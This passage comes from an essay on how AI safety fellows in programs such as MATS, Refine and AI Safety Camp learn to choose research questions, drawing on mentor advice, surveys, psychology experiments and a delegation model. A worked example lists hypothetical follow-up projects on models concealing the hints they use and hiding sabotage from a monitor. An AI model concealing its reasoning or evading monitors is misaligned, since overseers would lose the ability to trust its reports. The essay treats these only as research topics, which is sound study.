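Feedback on a choice of question doesn't always take months, either. Perez relies on quick experiments that often take a day or less, so he loses little if a direction turns out not to matter. A fellow who works this way could test a dozen of her own ideas in a month. She would mostly learn whether an effect exists and whether she can measure it. It is harder to test this way whether the effect matters, although Perez finds that a quick result helps when he asks other people about a direction's importance.

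### Learning by choosing badly

John Wentworth mentored the three MATS fellows who dropped two ideas in three weeks. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he recommends nearly the opposite route. He argues that alignment research has no paradigm, or shared set of concepts and methods, so researchers have to work out how to frame the problem as part of the job. He also argues that the field needs people who aren't committed to its senior researchers' strategies. He tells newcomers to ask what the field's most important problems are and how they will solve them, and to use knowledge that others in the field lack. He himself draws on systems biology and economics, among other fields. He says anyone with a broad technical background should "take a stab at the problem and see how it goes."

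Most of this concerns what the field needs and doesn't bear directly on how people learn. Wentworth is also writing for people who mostly have graduate-level skills and like the idea of choosing their own direction, and he acknowledges that others enter the field through mentors. But one of his points applies to fellows. He says that once someone has chosen a strategy, arguing for it doesn't make it more correct, and only the process that led to the choice matters. A fellow with an assigned question can memorize her mentor's reasons without ever going through that process.

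Learning this way can take a long time. In the comments on Wentworth's post, a reader asks whether eight weeks would be enough to try solving part of the problem and apply for a grant. Wentworth thinks that's short for doing anything at all and suggests 12 to 16 weeks, which is longer than the main phase of most fellowships. He also advises the reader to put more effort into writing up the process than the results.

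Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, took up alignment as a hobby in 2019. His first original ideas turned out to be bad. He then came up with others and blogged about them for about a year before applying for a grant. The fund rejected him but told him exactly what was missing, and a different funder offered him money a few months later. Byrnes learned by choosing his own questions, with some help from other people's feedback, but he had a full-time job to support him. A third commenter argues that working alone is slower and that supervision makes it much easier to develop intuitions, even if the supervisor works outside AI safety.

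A researcher who writes as TsviBT goes further than Wentworth. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT urges newcomers to study earlier work but defer to it as little as possible, because people can spend years on a line of research without questioning the assumptions that led them to it. TsviBT also advises them to invent proposals for safe AI and find out why each one fails, perhaps five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. Mentors, in TsviBT's view, should keep their advice abstract, like a climbing coach who suggests trying more varied methods but doesn't say where to put each foot.

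TsviBT offers this without evidence. He has spent about a decade working on the problem and mentoring others, with what he describes as unknown success. His advice is also meant only for people tackling the hardest parts of alignment, which few fellowship projects do. He and Nanda agree that beginners need many quick tests of their ideas, but they disagree about who should do the testing. TsviBT wants newcomers to find the flaws themselves, because someone who relies on a mentor's verdict will miss any flaw the mentor misses.

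People outside AI safety have had the same argument. *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, collects replies from other researchers, including two who advise against listening to mentors. Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher, thinks most of his mistakes came from heeding the criticisms of mentors he respected, and most of his best work began with ideas that everyone called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov, a cryptographer, says graduate school is the only place where people can fail as often as they need to. Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warns of survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice. He suspects that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

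Nanda concedes part of this. Many of the people he mentors start out too attached to flawed ideas and don't take criticism well, and he finds that seeing some of those ideas fail helps them. He says it can be good for a beginner to pursue something she's sure will be a great success and discover that she was wrong. That lesson requires an idea of her own, because if an assigned project fails, she can reasonably blame the person who assigned it.

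The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a fellow can learn this lesson from a failure without spending the whole fellowship on it. She can probably learn most of what there is to learn from a bad idea in a week. Nanda has beginners do projects of one to five days before they attempt anything longer. Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety career advice*, tells people who want to work without a mentor to pick research with fast feedback. *How to succeed as an early stage researcher*, which draws mainly on AI governance, tells beginners that all their project ideas are bad and recommends testing minimal versions, as a startup would.

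### What the MATS ratings measure

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows to rate themselves from 1 to 10 on four skills at the beginning and end of the program. It also asked mentors to rate their fellows on the same skills halfway through.

| Skill, and what MATS asked about | Average change in fellows' own ratings | Mentors' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: understanding of major organizations' agendas | +1.93 | 6.9 |
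| Depth: technical skills for the chosen research | +1.53 | 7.4 |
| Taste: ability to revise a research direction independently | +1.35 | 7.2 |
| Theory of change: understanding of AI risk and plans based on it | +1.25 | 7.0 |

The question about taste was "How well can you independently iterate on research direction?" A 5 meant the fellow could tell when she was stuck but couldn't necessarily find a direction that would work. An 8 meant she could typically identify and pursue fruitful directions on her own. The average gain was 1.35 points, a little under half the gap between those ratings. That would be a lot for ten weeks if the ratings were accurate.

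Fellows' taste scores rose less than their breadth or depth scores, as Nanda would predict for a skill with slow feedback. But the scales describe different things, so the gains may not be comparable. The taste question also lists designing and updating proposals, noticing confusion and correcting course as examples. A fellow could improve at all of these while working on an assigned question, without learning how to choose one.

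These ratings can't show which arrangement teaches more, because MATS reports one average for the whole cohort instead of separating fellows who chose their questions from those who didn't. There is also no comparison group of similar people who spent the winter elsewhere, and some fellows would have improved anyway. About 13 percent said they would otherwise have done alignment research with a mentor, and 24 percent said they would have done it without one. The mentors rated taste only once, so their 7.2 doesn't measure learning.

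Separate averages would be of limited help, because fellows' standards for rating themselves change as they learn. Suppose a fellow rates herself 6 at the start, when a fair judge would have given her 4. She then chooses her own question, makes several mistakes, and reaches a true 6 by the end. Because she now understands the scale, she rates herself 6 again, and the survey records no change even though she improved by two points. Another fellow who never had to choose a question might still overrate herself and add a point for the experience.

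MATS suggests a similar explanation for why some fellows' ratings fell. If choosing a question exposes a fellow's weaknesses more than working on an assigned project does, self-ratings will understate how well choosing teaches taste.

### Practicing choice inside an assigned project

A fellow with an assigned question can practice choosing in several ways, and the simplest takes a few minutes before each meeting. Nanda recommends that the fellow write down the questions she plans to ask her mentor and predict the answers. Suppose the fellow with the hint study expects her mentor to say that she should drop the metadata hints, which changed almost no answers. The mentor instead wants to know whether the model noticed them at all. She should then ask what prompted that question, and repeat the reasoning in her own words until the mentor agrees she has it right. Perez similarly tells people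 to propose next experiments whenever they present results. The person who has looked at the data most closely often has the best suggestions, and the fellow gets a reaction to her judgment every time.

She can also take charge of a sub-question. The mentor might give her two weeks to find out why the metadata hints fail, and let her decide how to approach it and when to stop. This is a small choice of question, but she sees how it turns out while the program is still running. Olah gives similar advice to PhD students whose interests differ from their advisor's. He says these students tend to propose compromises, which makes for worse research and deprives them of a chance to build taste. He suggests they either move to another group or adopt their group's interests for a while and try to exercise good taste within them.

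Researchers can learn from the results of other people's projects with little effort. In one of Olah's exercises, a researcher watches for someone else trying an idea she has had, then compares the result with what she expected. A fellowship suits a version of this exercise because many projects start and end together. A fellow could write down in week three what she expects from ten other projects and check her predictions at the final presentations. She would be testing her judgment against outcomes rather than a mentor's opinions, though ten weeks may not be long enough to show how important a project was.

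Fellows who write a research plan have to justify their question even if they didn't choose it, and they may discover while writing that they don't know why it matters. In winter 2023–24, every MATS fellow had to describe the risk their research addressed, explain how the work would reduce it, and plan a project. MATS alumni graded the plans out of 100, with 60 points for the first two parts, and the median score was 76.

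The plans seem to have helped fellows apply for their own funding, which is one practical test of independence. At the start of that program, 69 percent of fellows felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal. By the end, 82 percent felt confident or very confident. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work, funded 30 of the 42 fellows who applied. MATS credits much of this to the research plan, which it had modeled on the fund's application. But a fellow can write a convincing proposal for a question her mentor chose, so these results are better evidence that fellows learned to justify a project than that they learned to pick one.

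### Five ideas and two sets of scores

In Olah's first exercise, a researcher lists some ideas, has a mentor she respects rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones on which they still disagree after reflection. The exercise is more useful if she writes down her own scores first, as Nanda recommends. Suppose the fellow with the hint study does this in week four with five invented ideas for follow-up work, each of which would get up to a month.

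| Idea | Fellow | Mentor | Mentor's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Repeat the hint study on ten more models | 8 | 4 | Nobody would act differently on the answer |
| B. Compare hints that state the user's opinion with neutral hints | 6 | 7 | Cheap, and it bears on flattery |
| C. Train a model to mention every hint it uses | 9 | 5 | It might just learn to mention every hint it sees |
| D. Read 200 responses that conceal a hint and sort what the model wrote instead | 3 | 8 | It takes two days and will suggest better questions |
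| E. Test whether models that conceal hints can also hide sabotage from a monitor | 7 | 3 | Building the sabotage tasks would take the whole month |

The fellow's and mentor's scores differ by 3.6 points on average, and the fellow's least favorite idea is the mentor's favorite. They agree about B, so they can skip it.

With A, the fellow had asked whether she could do the work, and she could, but she hadn't asked what anyone would do with the result. She can ask that about every future idea without her mentor's help, so this is probably the most useful disagreement of the four.

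The mentor objects to a flaw in C's design. The fellow suggests including hints that don't affect the model's answer and counting how often the model wrongly claims to have used them. The mentor likes this and raises the score to 7. The idea was better than the fellow's description of it, so she should learn to check what else could produce a good result, but she needn't give up on training experiments.

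The fellow scored D low because reading transcripts didn't feel like research, but Nanda calls reading the data a fantastic use of time, particularly early in a project. The fellow can find out whether her mentor was right by reading transcripts for two days.

The fellow has found a public set of sabotage tasks that the mentor didn't know about, so the mentor raises E's score from 3 to 7. If the fellow had accepted the 3, the mentor's factual mistake would have taught her to avoid ambitious ideas.

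She could repeat the exercise a month later with new ideas and see whether the gap has narrowed. A smaller gap would mean she had learned to predict her mentor, which isn't quite the same as having good taste. She still needs to try some ideas on which they disagree, preferably ones that take little effort to test.

### More freedom in stages

If beginners need fast feedback first and choices of their own later, a program can hand over decisions gradually. MATS tells applicants that fellows develop research directions with their mentors, "with increasing independence throughout the program." It doesn't set a timetable, so mentors decide how quickly fellows gain that independence. A mentor who assigned the first question might hand over later decisions this way.

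| Period | What the mentor decides | What the fellow decides |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–3 | The question and the first experiment | How to run it, and what to propose next |
| Weeks 4–6 | The question | The next experiments and one sub-question |
| Weeks 7–12 | Whether to approve a major change | The direction of the project, and a plan for what follows it |
| Extension | Little, but the mentor still gives advice | The next question |

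The research plan falls near the middle, when the fellow knows enough about the work to judge the question herself and still has time to change it. Some mentors start the handover much earlier. Byron Cohen, the biosecurity mentor, lets his fellow explore several projects in the first week before picking one.

The extension matters most for learning to choose questions because it's the first stage long enough for a fellow to pick a question, work on it and see how it turns out. By then, she should have the quick-to-learn skills that Nanda wants beginners to learn first. She can therefore learn more from a failed project, because she can be fairly sure that her code wasn't the problem.

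But some fellows never reach the extension. MATS reports that it has accepted roughly 80 percent of extension applicants in recent cohorts, and not everyone applies. In winter 2023–24, about four in ten fellows went without an extension. If a program waits until the extension to let fellows choose their own question, these fellows will first have to choose one when they're on their own. A mentor could prevent this by setting aside five days in week eight for a small project on any question the fellow likes. Before it starts, both would write down how they expect it to go.

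## Do people work harder or better on ideas they chose themselves?

A fellow might work harder during those five days than in any other week of the program because the idea is hers. For this reason, Lee Sharkey won't assign research directions, but nobody seems to have tested his view in a safety fellowship by letting only some fellows choose their own ideas. The closest experiment took place in a startup course.

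### Startup ideas at a German university

*Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (Boss, Dahlander and colleagues, 2023) followed 939 undergraduates, mostly future engineers, through a compulsory business course. The students worked for 11 weeks in 310 teams, nearly all of three people. Each team produced a pitch deck, a short set of slides for persuading investors to fund a business.

The experiment randomly assigned students to choose their idea, their teammates, both or neither. Students who couldn't choose their idea received one of 15 one-page problem descriptions, which also hinted at a solution. The others spent a session coming up with their own idea, which had to solve a problem or add value, reach a market and earn revenue. Neither the students nor their instructors knew about the experiment.

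Forty entrepreneurs and investors then judged the decks without seeing the students' names. Three judges rated each deck's novelty, feasibility, market potential and chance of success, and how likely they would be to invite the team to a meeting. The judges also divided an imaginary $1 million among the decks they had read. The table compares each group with the teams that chose nothing, in standard deviations. The overall score averages all six measures.

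| What the team chose | Overall | Novelty | Feasibility | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates | +0.20 | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Idea | +0.40 | +0.51 | +0.21 | +0.50 |
| Both | +0.10 | +0.27 | −0.10 | +0.23 |

Teams that chose only their idea did best. A gain of 0.4 would put an average team ahead of about two-thirds of the teams with no choice. In the judges' original units, novelty rose from 3.0 to 3.8 out of 7, and the average imaginary investment rose from about $14,000 to $31,000. The differences in feasibility could all be due to chance. These estimates adjust for differences among instructors, judges and cohorts. Without the adjustments, the overall gain from choosing an idea is 0.27, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

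It's harder to say why these teams did better, but perhaps they just had better ideas. To check, Boss and colleagues had online raters compare short descriptions of the 15 assigned ideas and 15 of the chosen ones, and found no significant difference. But Si and colleagues found that short descriptions are a poor guide to how a project will turn out, so this is weak evidence that the ideas were equally good.

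The students may also have worked harder, but the experiment provides little evidence of it. Attendance hardly differed between the groups. Teams that chose their idea said it suited their interests and abilities better, and this better fit accounted for about 13 percent of the overall gain. Boss and colleagues attribute part of the rest to motivation and extra effort, but admit that their survey questions measured motivation badly.

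The most surprising result is that teams that chose both their idea and their teammates gained almost nothing from having the most freedom. They were very pleased with their projects, and their own estimates of success were about 14 percentage points higher than those of teams with no choice, but the judges' estimates were only 2 points higher. Boss and colleagues suspect that friends who like their own idea become confident too early and stop looking for problems. They reached this explanation by ruling out others, so it still needs to be tested directly.

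Participants in Neel Nanda's exploration phase also choose a partner and a problem. He judges their work after two weeks, which should catch a good deal of misplaced confidence. A pair that picked its own project and then met a distant mentor once a week would have less protection against it.

A startup course differs from a fellowship in ways that probably exaggerate the value of choosing. The students had to take the course, and the ideas assigned to them were random. A fellow with an assigned question has usually applied to work in that area, so the question is likely to suit her better than a random business idea suited a mechanical engineer. A fellow who turns down her mentor's question may also lose access to the mentor's code, data and unpublished results, whereas the students lost nothing by rejecting an assigned idea because their instructors had no such material to offer.

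The judges also never learned whether any of the businesses would work. Enthusiasm can improve a pitch, but it can't change an experimental result, such as whether a model mentions the hints it was given. Choosing their own ideas helped people most with novelty, but a fellow with twelve weeks may need feasibility more.

However, if choosing a question does make people more persistent, that persistence could matter much more in a fellowship than in the course. Fellows work full-time, often alone, while the course met for 90 minutes a week.

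### Puzzles, essays and a short menu

*The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) combined the results of 41 smaller psychology experiments on choice from the United States and Canada. The main outcome was intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. In a 1978 experiment, for example, some people chose three puzzles out of six and others were given three. Those who had chosen spent longer on puzzles in a free period afterwards.

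The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, between people who had a choice and people who didn't. Where it gives two numbers, they come from two standard methods of averaging.

| Outcome | Samples | Effect of having a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | 46 | 0.30 to 0.36 |
| Effort | 13 | 0.22 to 0.28 |
| Performance on the task | 13 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Feeling competent | 8 | 0.59 |
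| Later learning | 14 | 0.10, possibly chance |

People given a choice tried a little harder and did somewhat better. Having a choice increased how competent they felt more than how well they performed, which resembles what happened to the most confident startup teams.

Choosing a research question probably motivates fellows less than the average effect suggests. Patall and colleagues found an effect of 0.16 to 0.20 when people chose between whole activities. The effect was 0.25 to 0.31 among adults, compared with 0.55 among children. The biggest effects, around 0.6, came from choices that had nothing to do with what people were supposed to learn. The effect disappeared when people were rewarded for taking part but didn't choose the reward, though only five samples tested this. Fellows receive a stipend, and many hope for a paper and a job, so they have strong reasons to work hard on a question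 they didn't pick.

A single choice raised motivation by about 0.2, and two to four choices raised it by about 0.6. These figures come from different experiments, which varied in much more than the number of choices. They are still mildly encouraging for mentors who assign questions, because their fellows choose models, methods and next experiments every week.

More options don't necessarily help. In one experiment that Patall and colleagues describe, students were more likely to write an extra-credit essay, and wrote a better one, when they could pick from six topics instead of 30. By that standard, a mentor's list of five projects looks about right, and SPAR's list of more than 130 looks too long. Some psychologists have explained such results by arguing that choosing uses up a limited supply of self-control. But *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*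 (2021), in which 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people, found an effect of just 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. Another explanation may be that a long list takes too long to read.

When people don't choose for themselves, it can also matter who chooses for them. Patall and colleagues describe an experiment in which white American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, and Asian American children when someone they trusted chose for them. The samples were small, and later attempts to repeat the result only partly succeeded. Still, a fellow who joined a stream because she admires the mentor's work may not feel that an assigned question has been forced on her.

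These averages may be too high. Most of the experiments had fewer than 100 participants, and effects were about twice as large in published experiments as in unpublished ones. Patall and colleagues estimated that about ten unfavorable results were missing from their collection. Allowing for these reduces the effect on intrinsic motivation to between 0.21 and 0.24.

Research on how people learn physical skills is another reason for caution. Many experiments compared learners who controlled some part of their practice with learners who didn't, and the published results favored control. *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs* reports signs that favorable results were more likely to be published, and concludes that this, along with small samples, had "substantially exaggerated" the benefit. *Meta-Analytic Findings of the Self-Controlled Motor Learning Literature* describes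 that research in its subtitle as "underpowered, biased, and lacking evidential value."

Newer experiments suggest that feeling freer doesn't necessarily improve learning. In *Increased Perceptions of Autonomy Through Choice Fail to Enhance Motor Skill Retention* (2022), learners with a choice felt more autonomous but didn't learn significantly more, even compared with people who knew that someone else had picked their schedule. In *Autonomy supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition* (2025), supportive wording from instructors made learners feel freer but didn't make them more motivated or more skilled.

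These experiments suggest that a fellow could sincerely report a strong sense of ownership without doing better work because of it. But learning a movement in a laboratory is very different from spending three months on a research question, and the experiments don't overturn the findings about puzzles and essays.

A mentor who wants fellows to be motivated by choosing their own project probably has to offer a real choice. *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* reports four experiments with a video game that required physical effort. The results indicate that when a task is hard work, an illusion of control may not be enough to motivate people, and they may need actual control. Research is also hard work, and if a mentor offers three projects but only one comes with data and code, most fellows will notice that they don't have a real choice.

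### Effort against control

Even if choosing makes fellows try harder, a mentor still has to decide whether the extra effort is worth the risk that the fellow will pick something the mentor cares less about. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, analyzes this trade-off. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which often belongs to whoever knows more. A mentor may have the final word on a project and still approve whatever the fellow suggests, because only the fellow has looked into it.

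Their model fits a fellowship quite well. The mentor and fellow each try to find out which projects are good, and anyone who succeeds knows which project they like best. If the person in charge has found a favorite, that project goes ahead. If only the other person has found one, the person in charge accepts it, because picking blindly could be disastrous. If neither has found one, both get nothing.

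The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a fellowship.

- The mentor finds a favorite project with probability 0.6.
- The fellow finds one with probability *e*, which depends on how hard she looks. Looking costs her *e*²/2, so each further increase in *e* costs more than the last.
- Each of them gets a benefit of 1 from their own favorite.
- The fellow gets 0.5 from the mentor's favorite.
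- The mentor gets *a* from the fellow's favorite, where *a* lies between 0 and 1.

Start with the mentor in charge. The fellow's search makes a difference only when the mentor hasn't found a favorite, which happens with probability 0.4. She can expect

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4*e* − *e*²/2

A small increase in *e* gains her 0.4 for each unit and costs her *e*, so she stops when *e* reaches 0.4.

Now put the fellow in charge. If she finds a favorite, she gets 1. If she doesn't, she falls back on the mentor's, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to her on average. She can expect

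*e* + 0.3(1 − *e*) − *e*²/2

A small increase in *e* now gains her 0.7 times that increase, so she searches until *e* is 0.7. She tries harder because the mentor can no longer overrule what she finds.

| | Mentor in charge | Fellow in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow's effort, *e* | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chance that the mentor's favorite goes ahead | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Chance that the fellow's favorite goes ahead | 0.16 | 0.70 |
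| Chance of no useful project | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Mentor's expected benefit | 0.60 + 0.16*a* | 0.18 + 0.70*a* |
| Fellow's expected benefit, minus her effort | 0.38 | 0.545 |

Handing the decision to the fellow halves the chance of ending up with nothing, but the mentor's favorite idea then goes ahead less than a third as often. The mentor's expected benefit is the same either way when 0.42 = 0.54*a*, or *a* ≈ 0.78. The mentor should therefore hand over the decision only if the fellow's choice is worth more than about 78 percent as much to the mentor as the mentor's own. At 90 percent, handing it over raises the mentor's expected benefit from 0.74 to 0.81, but at 50 percent, it lowers the benefit from 0.68 to 0.53.

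The threshold depends on how much the mentor knows and how much the fellow likes the mentor's ideas. If the mentor finds a favorite with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, perhaps because they have no time to look, the threshold falls to about 0.71. If the fellow values the mentor's favorite at 0.8, being in charge raises her effort only from 0.4 to 0.52, and the threshold rises to 0.87. She would care about the project even without control, but she would also probably pick something close to the mentor's own choice, so the mentor would risk little by letting her choose.

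A program might reasonably decide differently from its mentors. In the original example, a program that counts the fellow's benefit as much as the mentor's should let the fellow choose once *a* exceeds about 0.47. When the fellow's choice is worth between 47 and 78 percent of the mentor's, the mentor prefers to keep control, even though their combined benefit would be greater if the fellow chose. A program that exists mainly to train fellows has some reason to push mentors to let fellows choose in those cases.

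The example is simplified in several ways. Effort here means looking for a good project, so the result doesn't show that a fellow would run her experiments more carefully. The example also holds the mentor's effort fixed, which Aghion and Tirole don't do in their full model, and gives one person the whole decision, while many MATS mentors share it. The assumed rise in effort from 0.4 to 0.7 is large compared with the modest effects of choice in the psychologists' experiments. If the fellow's effort rose less, the mentor would need to like her choice more for delegating to be worthwhile.

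Aghion and Tirole also showed that a busy superior gives subordinates more real authority without intending to. A mentor with eight fellows can't examine every project, so the fellows know their suggestions will often stand and have more reason to develop them. That is a benefit in the model, but real mentors do more than pick projects, and fellows miss that other help when a mentor is too busy to give it.

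### Freedom with and without a mentor

After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked fellows how much of its value had come from mentoring, and published some of their comments under each answer. The fellow who welcomed the "intellectual freedom and exploration" of having a distant mentor said mentoring added little or no value. This fellow called the mentor brilliant and always supportive of the fellow's ideas, but had to get research guidance from a research manager and other fellows. The fellow with two mentors, one of whom left the direction open, said mentoring had provided only a small part of the program's value.

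Fellows who found mentoring the most valuable part of the program described mentors who were closely involved. One praised the mentor's advice on directions and wrote, "I would have done waaaaay less valuable research on my own." Another had a mentor who read updates daily and sent new ideas several times a week. A third said their mentor helped set an ambitious agenda while "constantly empowering the team to drive it forward." That team seems to have felt that the project was theirs, although the mentor had a large part in choosing it.

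MATS picked these few comments as representative, and they don't show which fellows chose their own questions. Unhappy fellows were not typical, since the average rating for mentorship was 8.1 out of 10. But the comments suggest that freedom and guidance aren't opposites, because the fellows with distant mentors had plenty of freedom and wanted more guidance.

Patzak and Zhang (2025), in *Blending Teacher Autonomy Support and Provision of Structure in the Classroom*, reviewed 94 studies and found that researchers who study classrooms variously describe autonomy and structure as independent, equivalent or even opposite. A mentor who hears that fellows need autonomy could easily conclude that it is best to leave them alone.

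Fellows may also keep quiet about a question they dislike. MATS says fellows are sometimes reluctant to tell mentors about problems, because mentors help decide who continues in the program. Research managers can help. One mentor said a research manager had mostly helped them gauge how a fellow felt about the project's direction, and guessed that without this help the two would have settled on the same direction, but more slowly. A fellow said her research manager had given her room to question what she was working on.

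Judging by their own reports, mentors may overestimate what they gain from keeping control. One did say that a project on benchmarks for interpretability wouldn't have happened without MATS, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso said he made progress on important ideas he hadn't had time for. But far fewer mentors said the program had advanced their own agenda than had expected it to. MATS thinks first-time mentors hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks. If so, some of them would have given up less than they thought by letting a fellow choose. Slightly more mentors than expected said they had helped new researchers, which they could have done whoever chose the question.

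## What happened when programs asked participants to bring their own ideas?

Even when mentors let fellows choose their own questions, they usually provide the area, some advice and perhaps some code. A few programs have asked newcomers to come up with questions with much less help. Refine, which Adam Shimi ran in London in 2022, went furthest. Shimi wanted to create researchers with original agendas, but by his own count none of the five participants ended up with one.

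### Refine

Shimi had been through AI Safety Camp. He thought the programs of the time were mostly apprenticeships, in which newcomers worked on directions their supervisors had already established. He wanted to help people find new approaches to conceptual alignment research, which uses argument and mathematics more than experiments to work out how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. His role models were researchers like John Wentworth and Steve Byrnes, who had each developed his own agenda. He believed the field needed more variety than apprenticeships would produce.

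Conjecture, the AI safety company where Shimi worked, hosted the three-month program. Participants received about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing. They had no assigned mentors and didn't have to work on Conjecture's agenda or Shimi's ideas. They were to spend the first month comparing existing views of the alignment problem and the assumptions behind them. In the other two months, they would come up with "research bets," ideas promising enough to try for a few months, then test them and change or drop the ones that failed. Shimi hoped each participant would leave with one bet that deserved another six months of funding.

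Shimi reported the results a few weeks after the program ended, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, though neither was radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing one. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping a research field grow, for example by training people). The fifth felt they needed more skills before working directly on alignment. He scored this as zero out of five.

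He set a very demanding standard when he announced the program, saying fellows should finish with a bet worth six more months of work. Two participants seem to have roughly met it, and the third may have done so later. It's also hard to tell within weeks whether a new idea will grow into a distinct agenda.

In an exit survey, all the participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Together they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end. Others were critical, and some participants had already worked in alignment before they came. Shimi expected most of the participants, if not all, to make relevant contributions. But the participants had just spent three paid months on their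 own ideas, and Shimi had selected them, so their opinions are better evidence that they were satisfied than that the program succeeded.

### Why Refine missed its target

Shimi blamed how he had run the program. He had advertised mainly on websites and in chat groups that already supplied most recruits to AI safety, so his applicants resembled the people already in the field. He had no realistic chance of finding, say, a linguist or a sociologist.

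He also thought he should have selected harder for people who wanted to start conceptual work immediately, could cope with the emotional and material difficulties of working independently, could generate their own ideas, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these traits overall, but each had at least one that needed improvement.

The teaching was another weakness. The group mostly discussed two of Shimi's favorite concepts and gave feedback on ideas. Looking back, he would have started with explicit exercises, an overview of the state of the art, and a determined effort to find holes in participants' models of alignment. Participants eventually reached a deep understanding, but he thought that if they had reached it sooner, their advisers could have spent less time translating their ideas and more time improving them.

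Before the program, Shimi worried that knowing too much about alignment would limit what participants considered sensible. The three MATS fellows who dropped two ideas in three weeks had avoided reading about existing directions for a similar reason, and they also regretted it. These are only two cases, but they suggest that newcomers who have to find their own question need broad knowledge of the field sooner than those who start with a question from a mentor.

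Refine's length probably mattered too, although Shimi doesn't list it among his reasons. He hoped to produce more researchers like Byrnes, who had blogged for about a year before applying for a grant. A participant who spent the first month of Refine learning about the field had about eight weeks left to invent a research agenda.

Even without these problems, a cohort of five is too small to settle whether the idea can work. If each participant succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all five fail is (1 − p)⁵.

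| Chance that each participant succeeds | Chance of no successes among five |
|---|---|
| 5% | 77% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 45% | 5% |

If a program turned one in five newcomers into the founder of a radically new agenda, it would be a great success, yet about a third of its five-person cohorts would produce no founders, as Refine's did. Refine's result is good evidence only against a success rate of about half or higher, which nobody should have expected. There was also no comparison group. A reader asked Shimi whether anyone had similar statistics for MATS, and he didn't know of any. Five apprentices would quite possibly have scored zero on his measure too.

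Shimi decided against another cohort partly because a proper attempt would take more effort, and because MATS was growing and seemed willing to adopt some of his ideas. He also thought he was worse at field-building than almost everyone he knew who did it. He thought working with his research team at Conjecture, which studied why alignment is hard and how to approach it, was a more neglected use of his time.

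Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the hardest question, what it would take to solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought that might make sense if there was plenty of time, or if he had no plan of his own, but he did have one. This is a good reason for Shimi to do something else, but it gives a capable organizer without a competing plan much less reason to avoid running a second Refine.

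### Who supplied the questions at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has moved the choice of question from participants to established researchers and then to project leads. In the first five camps, participants brainstormed ideas together once admitted and formed teams around the ones they liked. The sixth camp, in 2022, offered "open problems proposed and supervised by mentors," including Wentworth. Since the eighth, in 2023, project leads have proposed the questions and recruited teams.

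In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, an organizer of the first camp and several recent ones calls the original process "kind of a mess." It was hard to coordinate, and some teams consisted of people who only superficially wanted the same thing. For example, three people might sign up to study whether AI models reason faithfully, when one wants to run thousands of prompts, another wants to define "faithful," and the third wants to write advice for regulators. A fellow who chooses a question alone doesn't have this problem, so the organizer's complaint counts against group brainstorming more than against letting newcomers choose.

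An independent alignment researcher interviewed a sample of participants and mentors in early 2022 for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*. Participants had picked projects that excited them and were glad to be working on them. But they had only about a hundred hours and mostly wanted to produce something they could be proud of, so they didn't aim as high as they could have. Most mentors put in little time, and teams made their own project decisions. To the interviewer's surprise, participants got little value from mentorship.

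The interviewer suspected that the sixth camp took its projects from mentors because some earlier participants had chosen badly and run into trouble. Mentors' topics would probably be better, but the interviewer wasn't sure this would outweigh the effect on how engaged the teams and mentors were. At least half the teams in that camp explored angles their mentors hadn't planned, which is unsurprising for part-time volunteers with little supervision. About three mentors gave slightly negative feedback, and three gave somewhat to very positive feedback.

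The organizers switched to project leads for practical reasons. Applicants can read a plan before they join, so teammates are more likely to want the same thing. Leads also choose their own teams, which used to be a huge job for the organizers. This helped the camp grow from 32 participants in the fourth edition to 130 in the ninth, not counting leads, and 192 in the tenth. The format is also cheap. AI Safety Camp estimated that the eleventh edition could run 25 projects for $40,000, or $1,600 each.

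The organizer who described the old process as a mess thinks the camp lost something when most participants stopped helping to create the projects, but that the change was worthwhile. Some leads have let their teams help decide what to do, despite the organizer's warnings about how this can go wrong. The organizer would like to see more of this, but only under leads who meet a higher standard.

Leads can also lose some control over their projects. Linda and Remmelt, the organizers of the 2024 camp, told prospective leads that a project was "totally in your hands" and that leads would choose the new direction when plans went wrong. But in a 2023 project on using language models to support human thinking, the lead fell ill at the start and often had to put other commitments first. According to AI Safety Camp (2023), the team pursued six main projects, several of them led by individual members.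 One member looked for a way to give a large model the benefits of further training done on a small one. Another team that year planned to study variations of a particular algorithm but spent most of its time discussing the foundations of agency. Most of that year's 14 teams were still working on their projects when the camp ended, though this is weak evidence of success.

### An outside assessment of the camp

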